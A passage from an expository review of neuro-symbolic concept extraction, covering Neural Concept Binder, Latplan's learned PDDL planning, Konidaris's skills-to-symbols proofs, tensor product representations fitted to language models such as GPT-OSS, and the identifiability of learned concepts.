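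On the version where only shape and colour matter, NCB beat the supervised codes when it had three or more examples per digit. Its developers attribute this to several digits sharing a colour in this version, so a supervised encoder that gets one colour wrong will misread several digits. NCB often has more than one code for the same colour, which may reduce the effect of such errors.

Each puzzle includes 90 example pictures, each labelled with one of nine digits, with ten pictures per digit. These labels only connect existing codes to digits, and nobody has to label anything as yellow or as a sphere.

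### Merging and deleting concepts

NCB keeps its concepts in a list of stored vectors, so people can change them without retraining the network. In the colour block of one CLEVR-Easy model, concepts 9 and 10 both covered purple objects, and concept 8 had no clear meaning. A user can merge the two purple concepts by changing every stored "10" to "9". If the user deletes the vectors for concept 8, its objects are assigned to the next nearest concept.

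People can also add concepts. Position varies continuously, so it clusters badly, and some blocks that encoded it produced many clusters. The developers simulated a user who replaced those clusters with examples of objects on the left and right of the picture. A classifier could then identify "left" and "right" from the new codes. They tried this on only one trained model.

NCB defines merging only within a block, which is a limitation because the blocks don't separate attributes perfectly. The developers found that a neural classifier used five codes to recognise large grey cubes, each from a different block. Four of them stood for grey, and one of these also covered red objects. A rule about grey objects would have to mention all four codes, because merging within blocks can't combine them.

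The developers also tried to automate revision with GPT-4. They had it list the properties of each concept's example pictures, then deleted a concept if its examples had no property in common and merged two concepts if their examples shared one. This improved the Sudoku results when there were few example pictures per digit but made them worse when there were more.

The harm came from inconsistent descriptions. If GPT-4 called one object "purple" and a similar one "violet", for instance, the examples of a good concept would seem to have nothing in common, and the concept would be deleted. On full CLEVR, GPT-4's descriptions led to far more deletions than the other revision method. It makes sense that the damage depended on the number of examples. With one or two pictures per digit, a decision tree can easily pick an irrelevant code that happens to fit, so removing codes helps even if some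 of them were useful. With ten pictures, the tree can mostly rule out irrelevant codes by itself, so removing codes does more harm than good when useful ones are lost.

The alternative, which the paper calls human revision, improved the results substantially, especially with few examples, but no people took part. Instead, the developers trained a decision tree on the true attribute labels, checked which concepts it relied on, and deleted the unimportant ones. They didn't simulate merging. The experiment therefore shows that deleting the right concepts would help, but not that a person could identify those concepts by looking at example pictures.

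### From pictures to a planning language

NCB's clusters reflect whatever helps to reconstruct images. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that clusters found without supervision are not guaranteed to be useful to a planner, which needs to know the effects of actions.

A classical planner describes a situation as a list of propositions, statements that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. The action "open door" might require "door unlocked" and "door closed", and make "door closed" false. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal. People normally write the propositions and actions by hand in a language such as PDDL, the standard input format for planners.

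*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2020) presents Latplan, which writes the PDDL itself. It learns from pairs of images showing a scene before and after one action, with no labels for the action or for what is in the scene.

The first component, called a state autoencoder, compresses an image into a string of 50 to 300 bits and rebuilds the image from them. Each bit becomes a proposition. Rounding ordinary numbers to 0 or 1 would leave training without a useful gradient, just as picking the nearest codebook entry does. Latplan instead computes each bit as

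z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ)

where l is the encoder's output, the sigmoid is the logistic function from the toy network, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. If l is 2 and the noise happens to be zero, z is 0.60 at the starting temperature of 5 and 0.98 at the final temperature of 0.5. The network can therefore learn from smooth values early on and gradually adapt to values near 0 and 1.

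The simplest way to get actions is to copy them from the data. If a pair of images is encoded as 0011 and then 0101, Latplan could write an action that requires exactly 0011, makes the second bit true and makes the third false. An early version did this, but it could only repeat transitions in its data. Later versions sort the transitions into a limited number of actions, up to 6,000, and learn what each one does in general.

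They predict the new state by rescaling the old state, adding a fixed vector for the action, and turning the result back into bits. Suppose the rescaling turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1, and any positive result becomes 1. Adding 3 gives 2 or 4, so the bit always becomes 1. Adding −3 gives −4 or −2, so it always becomes 0. Adding 0.5 gives −0.5 or 1.5, so it stays the same. No single number can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0, because adding the same amount to both leaves the larger value larger. Each action can therefore only set a bit to 1, set it to 0 or leave it unchanged, as the planning language requires.

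In practice, the learned rescaling sometimes reverses the order, and the action then flips the bit. Latplan handles this by writing a separate version of the action for each starting value. This usually adds few actions, but in one Sokoban model it increased the number of actions from 1,115 to more than 47,000.

The newest version learns preconditions by running the same mechanism backwards, predicting the old state from the new state and the action. All the parts train together, so the autoencoder learns bits that can rebuild the picture and that simple actions can describe. After training, Latplan writes the actions out as PDDL. A user then supplies one image of the start and one of the goal. Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, finds a plan, and the decoder turns each step back into a picture.

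### Latplan's plans

Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on image versions of six puzzles. The 8-puzzle has eight sliding tiles showing handwritten digits, and the 15-puzzle has tiles cut from a photograph of a mandrill. In LightsOut, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. A second version, Twisted LightsOut, distorts the picture. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes, and Blocksworld has four stackable blocks.

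They trained on 5,000 or 20,000 pairs of images, minus a tenth held back for tuning and testing. The 8-puzzle has 967,680 possible transitions, so Latplan saw about half of one percent of them. Each set of test problems had 40 problems, built to be 7 or 14 steps long. These are the results for the newest version with the planner setting that did best overall:

| Puzzle | Plans found | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
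|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Twisted LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, standard goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |

In total, 256 of the 280 problems (91%) ended with a valid plan. The planner guarantees only that a plan is correct according to the learned model, which can be wrong, so Asai and colleagues wrote a program for each puzzle to check the resulting pictures. The previous version, which guessed preconditions from bits that never varied when an action occurred, produced 213 valid plans. It solved only one Blocksworld problem and 14 in Sokoban, but it did better on the 15-puzzle, where all 40 plans were valid.

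These are good results for a system that starts with no vocabulary, but they are somewhat optimistic. For each puzzle, Asai and colleagues tried 30 settings of the network and reported the one that produced the most valid plans on the test problems. Someone with a new puzzle and no program to check the plans couldn't choose settings this way. The test problems also had fairly short solutions, whereas the hardest 8-puzzle positions take 31 moves.

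The learned vocabulary differs from one a person would choose. LightsOut has 25 lights, so 25 propositions would be enough, but one of Latplan's models used 35, along with 941 actions. An action in this language can't simply reverse a light's state, so a person would also need a separate action for each button and each combination of states of the lights it affects, or 512 in all. Asai and colleagues warn that individual bits don't necessarily match any human notion, which is why Latplan shows its plans as pictures.

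The system also assumes that the image shows everything relevant and that actions always have the same result. It needs retraining if a new object appears, because its propositions describe whole scenes and can't be reapplied to another object. The training pairs must cover the possible situations evenly, which is easy to arrange for a simulated puzzle but hard for a robot.

### Symbols that flip

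In the early state autoencoder, some bits changed at random when it encoded the same image twice, or the same image with a little noise. These bits were surplus capacity, and the decoder had learned to ignore them, so the reconstructions stayed accurate and didn't reveal the problem.

A planner treats two strings that differ in one bit as two different situations, even if both describe the same arrangement of tiles. It may then search the same position many times, or fail to find a plan that exists if one action leads to the first string and the next action starts only from the second. Asai and colleagues argue that a bit that changes while the world stays the same lacks designation in Newell and Simon's sense, because it isn't tied to anything in the world.

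Turning off the noise after training stops the same image from producing different strings. It doesn't help when the image itself is noisy, because a bit with a probability near 0.5 can still change with a few pixels. The cause is a term in the training loss that pulls each bit's probability of being true, q, towards a preset value ε:

cost = q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The usual choice is ε = 0.5. The loss then gives no penalty to a bit that behaves like a coin toss but penalises one that is nearly always false, so it pushes bits toward randomness wherever the picture doesn't determine them. Asai and colleagues instead set ε to 0.1, which gives a coin-toss bit a penalty of 0.51 and a bit with a 10% chance of being true no penalty. Unneeded bits therefore settle at false, much as a database treats unlisted facts as false.

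With this change, the bits varied less when the researchers added noise to the images, and the planner less often ran out of states to search before finding a plan. The best results changed little. Using the same planner setting as above, the researchers got 256 valid plans with ε = 0.1 and 248 with ε = 0.5. When the start and goal images were noisy, these numbers fell to 238 and 236, so the new value, ε = 0.1, still gave slightly more valid plans, but its count fell more. The effect was probably small partly because the researchers again picked the best network for each puzzle, which would tend to exclude the least stable networks with either value. The change probably matters more to someone who can train only one network.

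### Starting from what a robot can do

Latplan has to learn its actions and propositions together. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) assumes that a robot already has its actions, which are skills such as picking up a key, and works out which propositions the robot needs to plan with them.

One example is a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. Its cameras and joints produce an enormous number of possible readings. But if it has skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, it needs only four propositions to plan: the robot is near the key, it is next to the lock, it is holding the key, and the lock is open. Better cameras would make the skills harder to build but wouldn't change this list.

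Each skill has a set of states in which it can start, called its initiation set, and a set of states in which it can end. A proposition is a name for a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to it. Konidaris and colleagues then ask what a planner must know to be sure that a plan will run. Suppose the robot begins somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to run if and only if

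Z ⊆ I₁ and Image(Z, 1) ⊆ I₂

where I₁ and I₂ are the two initiation sets, ⊆ means "is contained in", and Image(Z, 1) is every state that skill 1 could lead to from Z. A longer plan repeats the second check for each further skill. So a vocabulary that can express each skill's initiation set, and can compute the image, is sufficient to decide whether any plan will run. It is also necessary, because the condition is "if and only if", and any other correct test must amount to the same checks. A goal counts as one more skill, which can start only once the goal has been reached.

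This is a stronger result than any for Latplan. In theory, Latplan's training objective would also rule out invalid states and transitions if the learned probabilities matched the true ones exactly, but Asai and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't achieve an exact match. Konidaris and colleagues also solve part of the grounding problem by construction, since each symbol comes with a test that the robot can run on its own sensor readings.

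### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only under certain conditions, and several of them are hard to meet:

- The robot already has a finite set of skills, and every plan consists of these skills alone. The symbols may leave out a distinction that matters to people if no skill depends on it.
- The planner knows exactly where each skill can start and where it can end, including outcomes that hardly ever happen.
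- A plan counts only if it is certain to run. One that works 99% of the time fails the test.
- The image is possible to compute with symbols. This can fail completely, for example if a skill sends every starting state to its own unrelated end state.

To meet the last condition, Konidaris and colleagues restrict the kinds of skill they allow. In the simplest case, where a skill ends must not depend on where it started in any way that affects which skills can run next. A robot hand that moves to a button may stop slightly to the left or right of centre, as long as it can press the button from either position. "Walk through the door you are facing" breaks the rule because different doors lead to different rooms, but it can be split into a separate skill for each door. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) calls the assumption "somewhat restrictive" and notes that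 it often fails for skills as given but can hold after such a split.

A skill may also change only some parts of the state, such as the position of one cup. Konidaris and colleagues prove that their method for writing PDDL still works in this case, provided that the new values don't depend on the starting state. If the new values depend on the starting state only in ways that never affect the next skill, the planner still correctly predicts whether a plan will run, but it may not predict the exact resulting states correctly.

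They tested the method in a simulated playroom with 33 sensor measurements and skills for moving a hand, an eye and a marker and for using objects. Given sets they had specified by hand, the method produced 20 symbols. The hardest task was to make a toy monkey cry out by throwing a ball at a bell with the music on and the lights off. A standard planner found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds, while a simple search using the sets directly took about 3 seconds.

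Sets learned from experience did not work. In the playroom, the hand must be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill that moves the hand brings it to within the same distance. One decision tree trained on the robot's experience put an edge of the pressing range at 0.0459. Moving the hand can leave it at 0.048, where pressing would work but the tree predicts that it won't, so the containment check fails. An error this small would hardly matter in most applications of machine learning, but here it prevents the proof, and the planner rejects a plan that always succeeds.

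Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. The planner estimates the chance that each skill can run, given that the earlier ones did, and multiplies these chances. A plan with two skills whose chances are 90% and 80% has a 72% chance of running. A slightly wrong boundary lowers the estimate a little instead of ruling the plan out. They proved a matching sufficiency result for this version and used it on a real robot, which learned its symbols from camera data, map locations and joint angles. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which the robot had to detect before it could take out a bottle.

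### Later systems and the need for labels

The method in *From Skills to Symbols* needs no concept labels, but somebody has to supply the skills. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) removes part of this requirement by connecting the method to GRAIL, a robot architecture that finds its own goals and learns skills for reaching them. The symbols are also specific to the task in which the robot learned them, which *Learning Portable Representations* describes as a major shortcoming.

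Ugur and colleagues review several newer robot systems. One, DeepSym, passes what the robot sees through a layer of bits and trains the network to predict the effect of an action on an object. Objects that behave alike tend to get the same bits, and people can recognise the resulting symbols as "rollable" or "insertable". A decision tree turns the predictions into planning rules, which the robot used to build towers of different heights. The original could handle only one or two objects at a time, but later versions learn relations among larger groups. None of these versions needs concept labels, although the robot starts with a fixed list of actions.

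Predicting the effect of one action well doesn't guarantee good multi-step plans, so other systems choose their symbols for how well they support planning. According to Ugur and colleagues, one such line of work learns from demonstrations and defines new symbols in terms of high-level ones that people have provided. In a follow-up, the system queries an expert as it learns. Another recent system finds action symbols in human demonstrations and uses a vision-language model to name them.

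*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both symbols and skills from raw demonstrations. According to the paper, it is the first system to do so with symbols that can express relations between objects. It addresses limits of both Latplan, whose propositions can't be reapplied to new objects, and *From Skills to Symbols*, which needs the skills in advance.

| System | What it learns from | What people provide | Concept labels needed |
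|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | Pairs of images | Evenly sampled examples of valid actions | No |
| *From Skills to Symbols* | The robot's use of its skills | The skills | No |
| DeepSym | The robot's own experiments with objects | A list of actions | No |
| *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* | Raw demonstrations | The demonstrations | No |
| Planning-based systems that build on given symbols | Demonstrations | Demonstrations and some high-level symbols | Yes, in part |

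Demonstrations carry information that random experience lacks. A person who demonstrates how to make tea goes through the states that matter and skips most of the others, so the system has far fewer possible distinctions to choose from. Demonstrations still don't count as concept labels, because nobody has to mark when "holding the cup" becomes true. Latplan and DeepSym don't use demonstrations, and they have been tested only on puzzles and simple objects on a table.

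## Symbols in combination: roles and fillers

Neural Concept Binder records which colour belongs to which object by giving every object its own slot. Language models have no such slots, but they rarely confuse "cats chase dogs" with "dogs chase cats". They would if their vectors were plain sums of concept vectors. If "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3) and "chase" is (0, 2), both sentences add up to (3, 6), because the order of addition makes no difference. Cognitive scientists call the problem of representing which concept belongs to which object or role the binding problem.

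Using a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", would solve this, but nothing would connect the two vectors for cats. Clusters that combine several properties have the same flaw.

### Binding and unbinding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (the elements), each paired with a role (the element's position). In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, combines a filler's vector with its role's vector by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other and arranging the results in a table.

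Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

| Structure | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| cats ⊗ object | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

The two sentences now have different encodings, and we can recover the words from each by unbinding, a procedure that Zhang and McCoy (2026) describe in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. For each role, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, this vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the "cats chase dogs" table are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which gives (2, 1), or "cats". For the object, the vector is (0, 1), which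 gives (1, 3), or "dogs".

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the subject and object roles had the same vector, the two sentences would again have the same encoding. Researchers call such an encoding a bag of words because it records which words are present but not their order.

Roles can have parts. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) encodes the position between two letters x and y as x ⊗ y, so the same vector can be a filler in one place and part of a role in another.

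A real network's encoding is a list of numbers, not a table, and its numbers needn't line up with the table's entries. The formula that researchers fit to networks therefore has an extra step:

encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a filler and each r is its role. The matrix W turns the table into a vector of the right length, stretching and rotating it as needed, and b is a constant vector.

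### Replacing a network's encodings

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this structure when nobody has built it in. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Freeze a trained network and save its encodings of many inputs.
2. Choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
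3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b, so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the saved encodings.
4. Give the formula's encodings of new inputs to the rest of the network, and count how often the whole output is still right.

They began with 120 small networks, ten copies of each of four designs on each of three tasks. The tasks were to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends, so that QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. They tried five role schemes on every network:

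| Role scheme | Role of M in the list QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3% for the other. The bag of words did badly on all 12. Left-to-right roles mostly worked better for copying, and right-to-left roles for reversing.

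The neighbours scheme did worse than the bidirectional one even though it has about 35 times as many roles, and so more numbers to adjust, which alone might have given it a better fit. The comparison is slightly unfair to the neighbours scheme, which can't distinguish AAABAA from AABAAA because both contain the same letters with the same neighbours. A later test avoided this problem by using lists of nouns with no repeated words, and a scheme with 12 roles still beat one with 301.

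Another control trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't require remembering the input order. The bag of words fitted these networks reasonably well, so DISCOVER doesn't detect strong order information in every network. However, the best scheme for each design reached only 87% to 98%, which suggests that the sorting networks had a less regular structure or used roles that weren't tested.

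### Seven language models

A language model reads from left to right and produces a vector for every token, so the vector at the full stop is the first that could represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues took the full-stop vectors from seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and trained a separate network to rebuild the preceding text from them. They then gave this network the formula's vectors instead.

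For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the rebuilt text was always correct. For lists of three to five nouns, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the model's own, and for more complex sentences they worked better. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network rebuilt 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors but only 71% from the model's own.

McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the real vectors have the formula's structure with noise added, and that the formula supplies a clean version. That may be right, but the formula also receives the correct words and roles for every sentence, so it can restore words that the model's own vector has blurred or lost. The 96% shows that the formula's vectors are readable, but not how much of the real vector the formula accounts for.

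Zhang and McCoy measured this more directly, using a similar formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models built to encode sentences. For three general language models, they report only that it explained more than 60%. The sentences differed in only three words, so the remaining variation must also depend on those words. It could come from interactions between them, such as a verb changing how the model encodes its subject.

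For the complex sentences, roles based on word order surprisingly fitted the full stops much better than roles based on grammar, even when McCoy and colleagues trained the separate network to write out a sentence's grammatical structure. Full stops seem to mainly record each word's position.

### Four domains in GPT-OSS

Because a separate network rebuilt the text, these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every part of the input that varied between examples, then had the model answer using the replacements.

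The six tasks covered four domains. In arithmetic, the model had to work out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it chose the conclusion that followed from two premises. In coding, it predicted the output of a short Python program. The three language tasks were to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

The best roles were specific to each task and were based on the assumption that each token's vector also records the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in the role of "subject noun, recorded at the object noun". With these roles, accuracy was always within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

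This is a strong result, since the formula replaced everything the model had computed about the varying input. But the test counts correct answers, so it doesn't check whether the model makes the same mistakes as before. That matters most for logic, where GPT-OSS was right only 76% of the time to begin with.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Since the formula is a sum, we can change one part of an encoding and leave the rest alone. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", we compute

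new encoding = old encoding − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

If the task is to make the sentence passive, the model should now write "the clever lawyer was helped by the doctor". In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues made the matching change to every vector that should contain a record of the edited word. They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. These are some of the results:

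| Task | Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Coding | Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0 |
| Coding | Change which function the program calls | 95 |
| Changing tense | Move an adjective | 98.0 |
| Changing tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8 |
| Changing tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other edits must have done worse. Still, the edits show that the model makes some use of the pattern that the formula describes in the vectors.

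Changing only the edited word's own vectors worked almost as well when the edit replaced one word with another, but much less well when it moved a word to a new role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors, but spreads information about its role across many places.

An edit might also succeed by changing "fifth word" to "eighth word", without involving grammar at all. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these:

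- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they change the grammar differently. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on their own type of sentence. In 12 of the 16 mismatched tests, they succeeded at most 7% of the time. In the other four, all with relative clauses, they succeeded 38% to 61% of the time, so word order seems to explain part of the effect there.

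### Pairs left out of the fit

Good accuracy alone doesn't show that a network combines roles and fillers. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can give every pair its own entry, and W then works as a lookup table. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" would have nothing in common, which tensor products were meant to avoid.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building two networks with known structure. One encoded lists with a tensor product, and the other used an unrelated random vector for every pair. DISCOVER fitted both well. But when the researchers left certain pairs out of the fit and then tested the formula on lists containing those pairs, it succeeded only on the tensor-product network.

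They then used this test on the trained networks. For example, they might fit the formula without any list that has C in third place, then test it on lists that do. A lookup list can place the familiar letters but has to guess where the others go. With three unfamiliar letter-position pairs, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it can expect to guess the right one at most one time in six.

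The formula clearly beat this baseline on all the small networks except standard Transformers (the design behind most language models) trained to interleave. It also clearly beat it on the full stops of all seven language models, except in some first layers, and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. This is the study's best evidence, because the formula can predict an unseen pair only if the network encodes the pair's parts consistently.

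The result depends on a penalty for using more dimensions than the fit needs. In three of the language models, accuracy with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty probably doesn't create the structure, since the same procedure failed on the network with random vectors.

Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS. With two unfamiliar pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 8% to 43%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. There are few digits and only three places to put them, so the model may have a separate encoding for each combination. Edits to the numbers still worked well, which shows that a successful edit doesn't require systematic binding.

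### Other ways to bind

These experiments can't show that networks use tensor products in particular. A simpler scheme multiplies the filler and role number by number, so that "cats" (2, 1) and the subject role (1, 0) give (2, 0). Those two numbers are the diagonal of the table for cats ⊗ subject, and W can pick them out. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes of this kind are special cases of their formula. DISCOVER can therefore fit any of them but can't tell which one a network uses. McCoy and colleagues claim only that networks bind by multiplying and combine by adding, as all these schemes do.

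Binding by addition is a more serious alternative. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model could add one tag to its vectors for "Pete" and "jam" and another to those for "Ann" and "pie". To retrieve what Ann loves, it would look for the tag that matches hers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of this idea. The test subtracts the average vector for one tag at the question, adds the average for the other, and checks whether the model now gives the other pair's answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) proposes that models gather information about a group, such as Ann and pie, in the vector of its last member, and studies how models use the group's position to retrieve the answer.

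Adding a tag to each word works because the words have separate vectors. It fails if one vector has to hold everything, since cats + subject + dogs + object equals dogs + subject + cats + object. In the small standard Transformers, each vector needs to hold only one letter and its position, so adding the two would be enough, and the formula can reproduce addition. The full stops are therefore better evidence for multiplication than those Transformers are.

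*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) finds related structure in OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. The squares are the roles and the colours are the fillers, and unbinding recovers the colour on each square.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether three newer language models represent who did what to whom. For sentences about a given pair of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, a linear classifier was 98% to 99% accurate at identifying which of them was acting. When they trained it on some pairs and tested it on another, its accuracy was only 59% to 64% at the best position they tried.

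This poor transfer is consistent with shared roles. Under the formula, moving "cats" from subject to object changes the encoding by cats ⊗ (object − subject), while moving "dogs" changes it by dogs ⊗ (object − subject). These are different directions, so a classifier trained to detect one needn't detect the other. We would also expect poor transfer if every word-role pair had its own separate vector, so the result doesn't show whether roles are shared.

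### Who supplies the roles

In DISCOVER, people choose the fillers and the role scheme, and the method checks whether the network's vectors fit them. It therefore doesn't discover symbols in the way most methods for extracting concepts do. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote the roles using their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, Python and grammar. They did this to separate the question of how networks encode structure from that of which structure they encode. An earlier version, from 2020, learned its own roles on a small network.

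A good fit also doesn't mean that the network uses every distinction in the scheme. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that only counts from the left, because the formula doesn't have to depend on the count from the right. Finding the roles the network uses would require simplifying the scheme repeatedly until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues did not do.

Sparse autoencoders don't need roles specified in advance, but they return a flat list of latents. Zhang and McCoy compared trained TopK autoencoders with ones they calculated from the formula, giving each pair, such as "actor as subject", its own latent. They measured how often the latent for a pair was more active on a sentence with that pair than on one without it. The trained autoencoders scored 73% to 98%, and the calculated ones 95% to 100%. So training without roles can find many of the pairs. But the list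 of latents doesn't show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler, which is information a reasoning program would need.

### Where the formula fails

The formula doesn't fit every network. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and reported several failures. No role scheme fitted a network that read digits in both directions, but that network reproduced only 83% of its lists, so it may not have had a reliable structure to find. Four older models trained on natural sentences were close to a bag of words for most purposes, and no scheme fitted one of them, Skip-thought, well.

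The successes with newer models come from short lists, template sentences and problems that a simple program could solve. Ordinary text mixes this kind of structure with idioms, vague references and half-finished sentences, whose roles are much harder to identify.

Many studies have found that networks have trouble with familiar words in new positions, which should be easy if they combine roles and fillers systematically. For example, a network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever a subject often makes mistakes when it appears as an object. The tests on unfamiliar pairs don't contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues left those pairs out of the fit, but the networks had seen them in training. They suggest that a network may develop consistent encodings only for combinations it was trained on. A symbolic program that has the word "hedgehog" and a rule for objects can combine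 them without having seen the combination before.

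## Whether the same data yield the same concepts

If someone reruns an extraction method on the same data and gets a different list of concepts, they may have to rewrite every rule that used the old list. A rule about hedgehogs, for example, works only while the program has a symbol for hedgehogs. Konidaris and colleagues could prove which symbols a robot needs for planning because the robot's skills determine them, but most extraction methods have nothing comparable to determine which concepts are needed.

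Concepts are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as renaming. To make this exact, we can treat concepts as hidden causes of the network's vectors. A model then consists of some concepts, how often each occurs, and a process that turns concepts into vectors. The concepts are identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and predict the same distribution of vectors differ only in harmless ways. This definition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more can't make unidentifiable concepts identifiable.

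### Two explanations of the same recordings

Squires and Ravikumar show such a failure with only two possible observations, u and v, which each make up half of the data. To make their example concrete, suppose u is a recording with birdsong and v is a recording without any. Here are two models that explain the recordings:

| | Noisy model | Exact model |
|---|---|---|
| How often each concept occurs | a: 3/4, b: 1/4 | c: 1/2, d: 1/2 |
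| What each concept yields | a: u two thirds of the time, otherwise v. b: always v | c: always u. d: always v |
| Predicted share of u | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What u indicates | a | c |
| What v indicates | a or b, equally likely | d |

In the noisy model, a could be "bird present" and b "no bird", with birds staying silent a third of the time. In the exact model, c is "song" and d is "no song". Both models predict song in half of the recordings, so no number of recordings can favour either one. But a program that uses the noisy model should give a silent recording a 50% chance that a bird was present, while the exact model includes no concept for a silent bird.

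Infinitely many other models fit equally well. Birds could be present in any fraction w of the recordings, from half to all of them, as long as they sing in 1/(2w) of the recordings where they are present. The models differ in how much of the variation comes from imperfect measurement and how much from the world itself.

### Rotations and the impossibility results

Removing the noise doesn't make the concepts unique. Suppose a network represents two independent concepts, size and brightness, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density at a point (x, y) is proportional to

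exp(−(x² + y²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of data is therefore round, and we can turn the axes by any angle without changing it. After a turn of 45 degrees, the new concepts are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. One runs from "small and dark" to "large and bright", and the other from "large and dark" to "small and bright". These are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. An object that scored (1, 1) now scores (1.41, 0), and nothing in the data shows which description is right.

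This example combines concepts only linearly. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen studied the case where a process can combine independent concepts in any nonlinear way. Squires and Ravikumar cite their work for the conclusion that independence alone then gives no meaningful guarantee, even without noise.

The best-known result of this kind is a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2018). A representation is disentangled if each of its parts tracks one underlying concept. The theorem says that for any two or more independent concepts with a probability density, Gaussian or not, there is another set of concepts that mixes the originals together but produces exactly the same data. A representation that is disentangled for one set must be entangled for the other, and an unsupervised method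 can't determine which set is the true one.

We can build such a mixture from the Gaussian example. We stretch each concept's scale until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the axes, then undo the stretching. The new concepts have the same distribution as the old ones, but each now depends on several of the originals. If the process that turns concepts into data first reverses these steps, it produces the same data as before.

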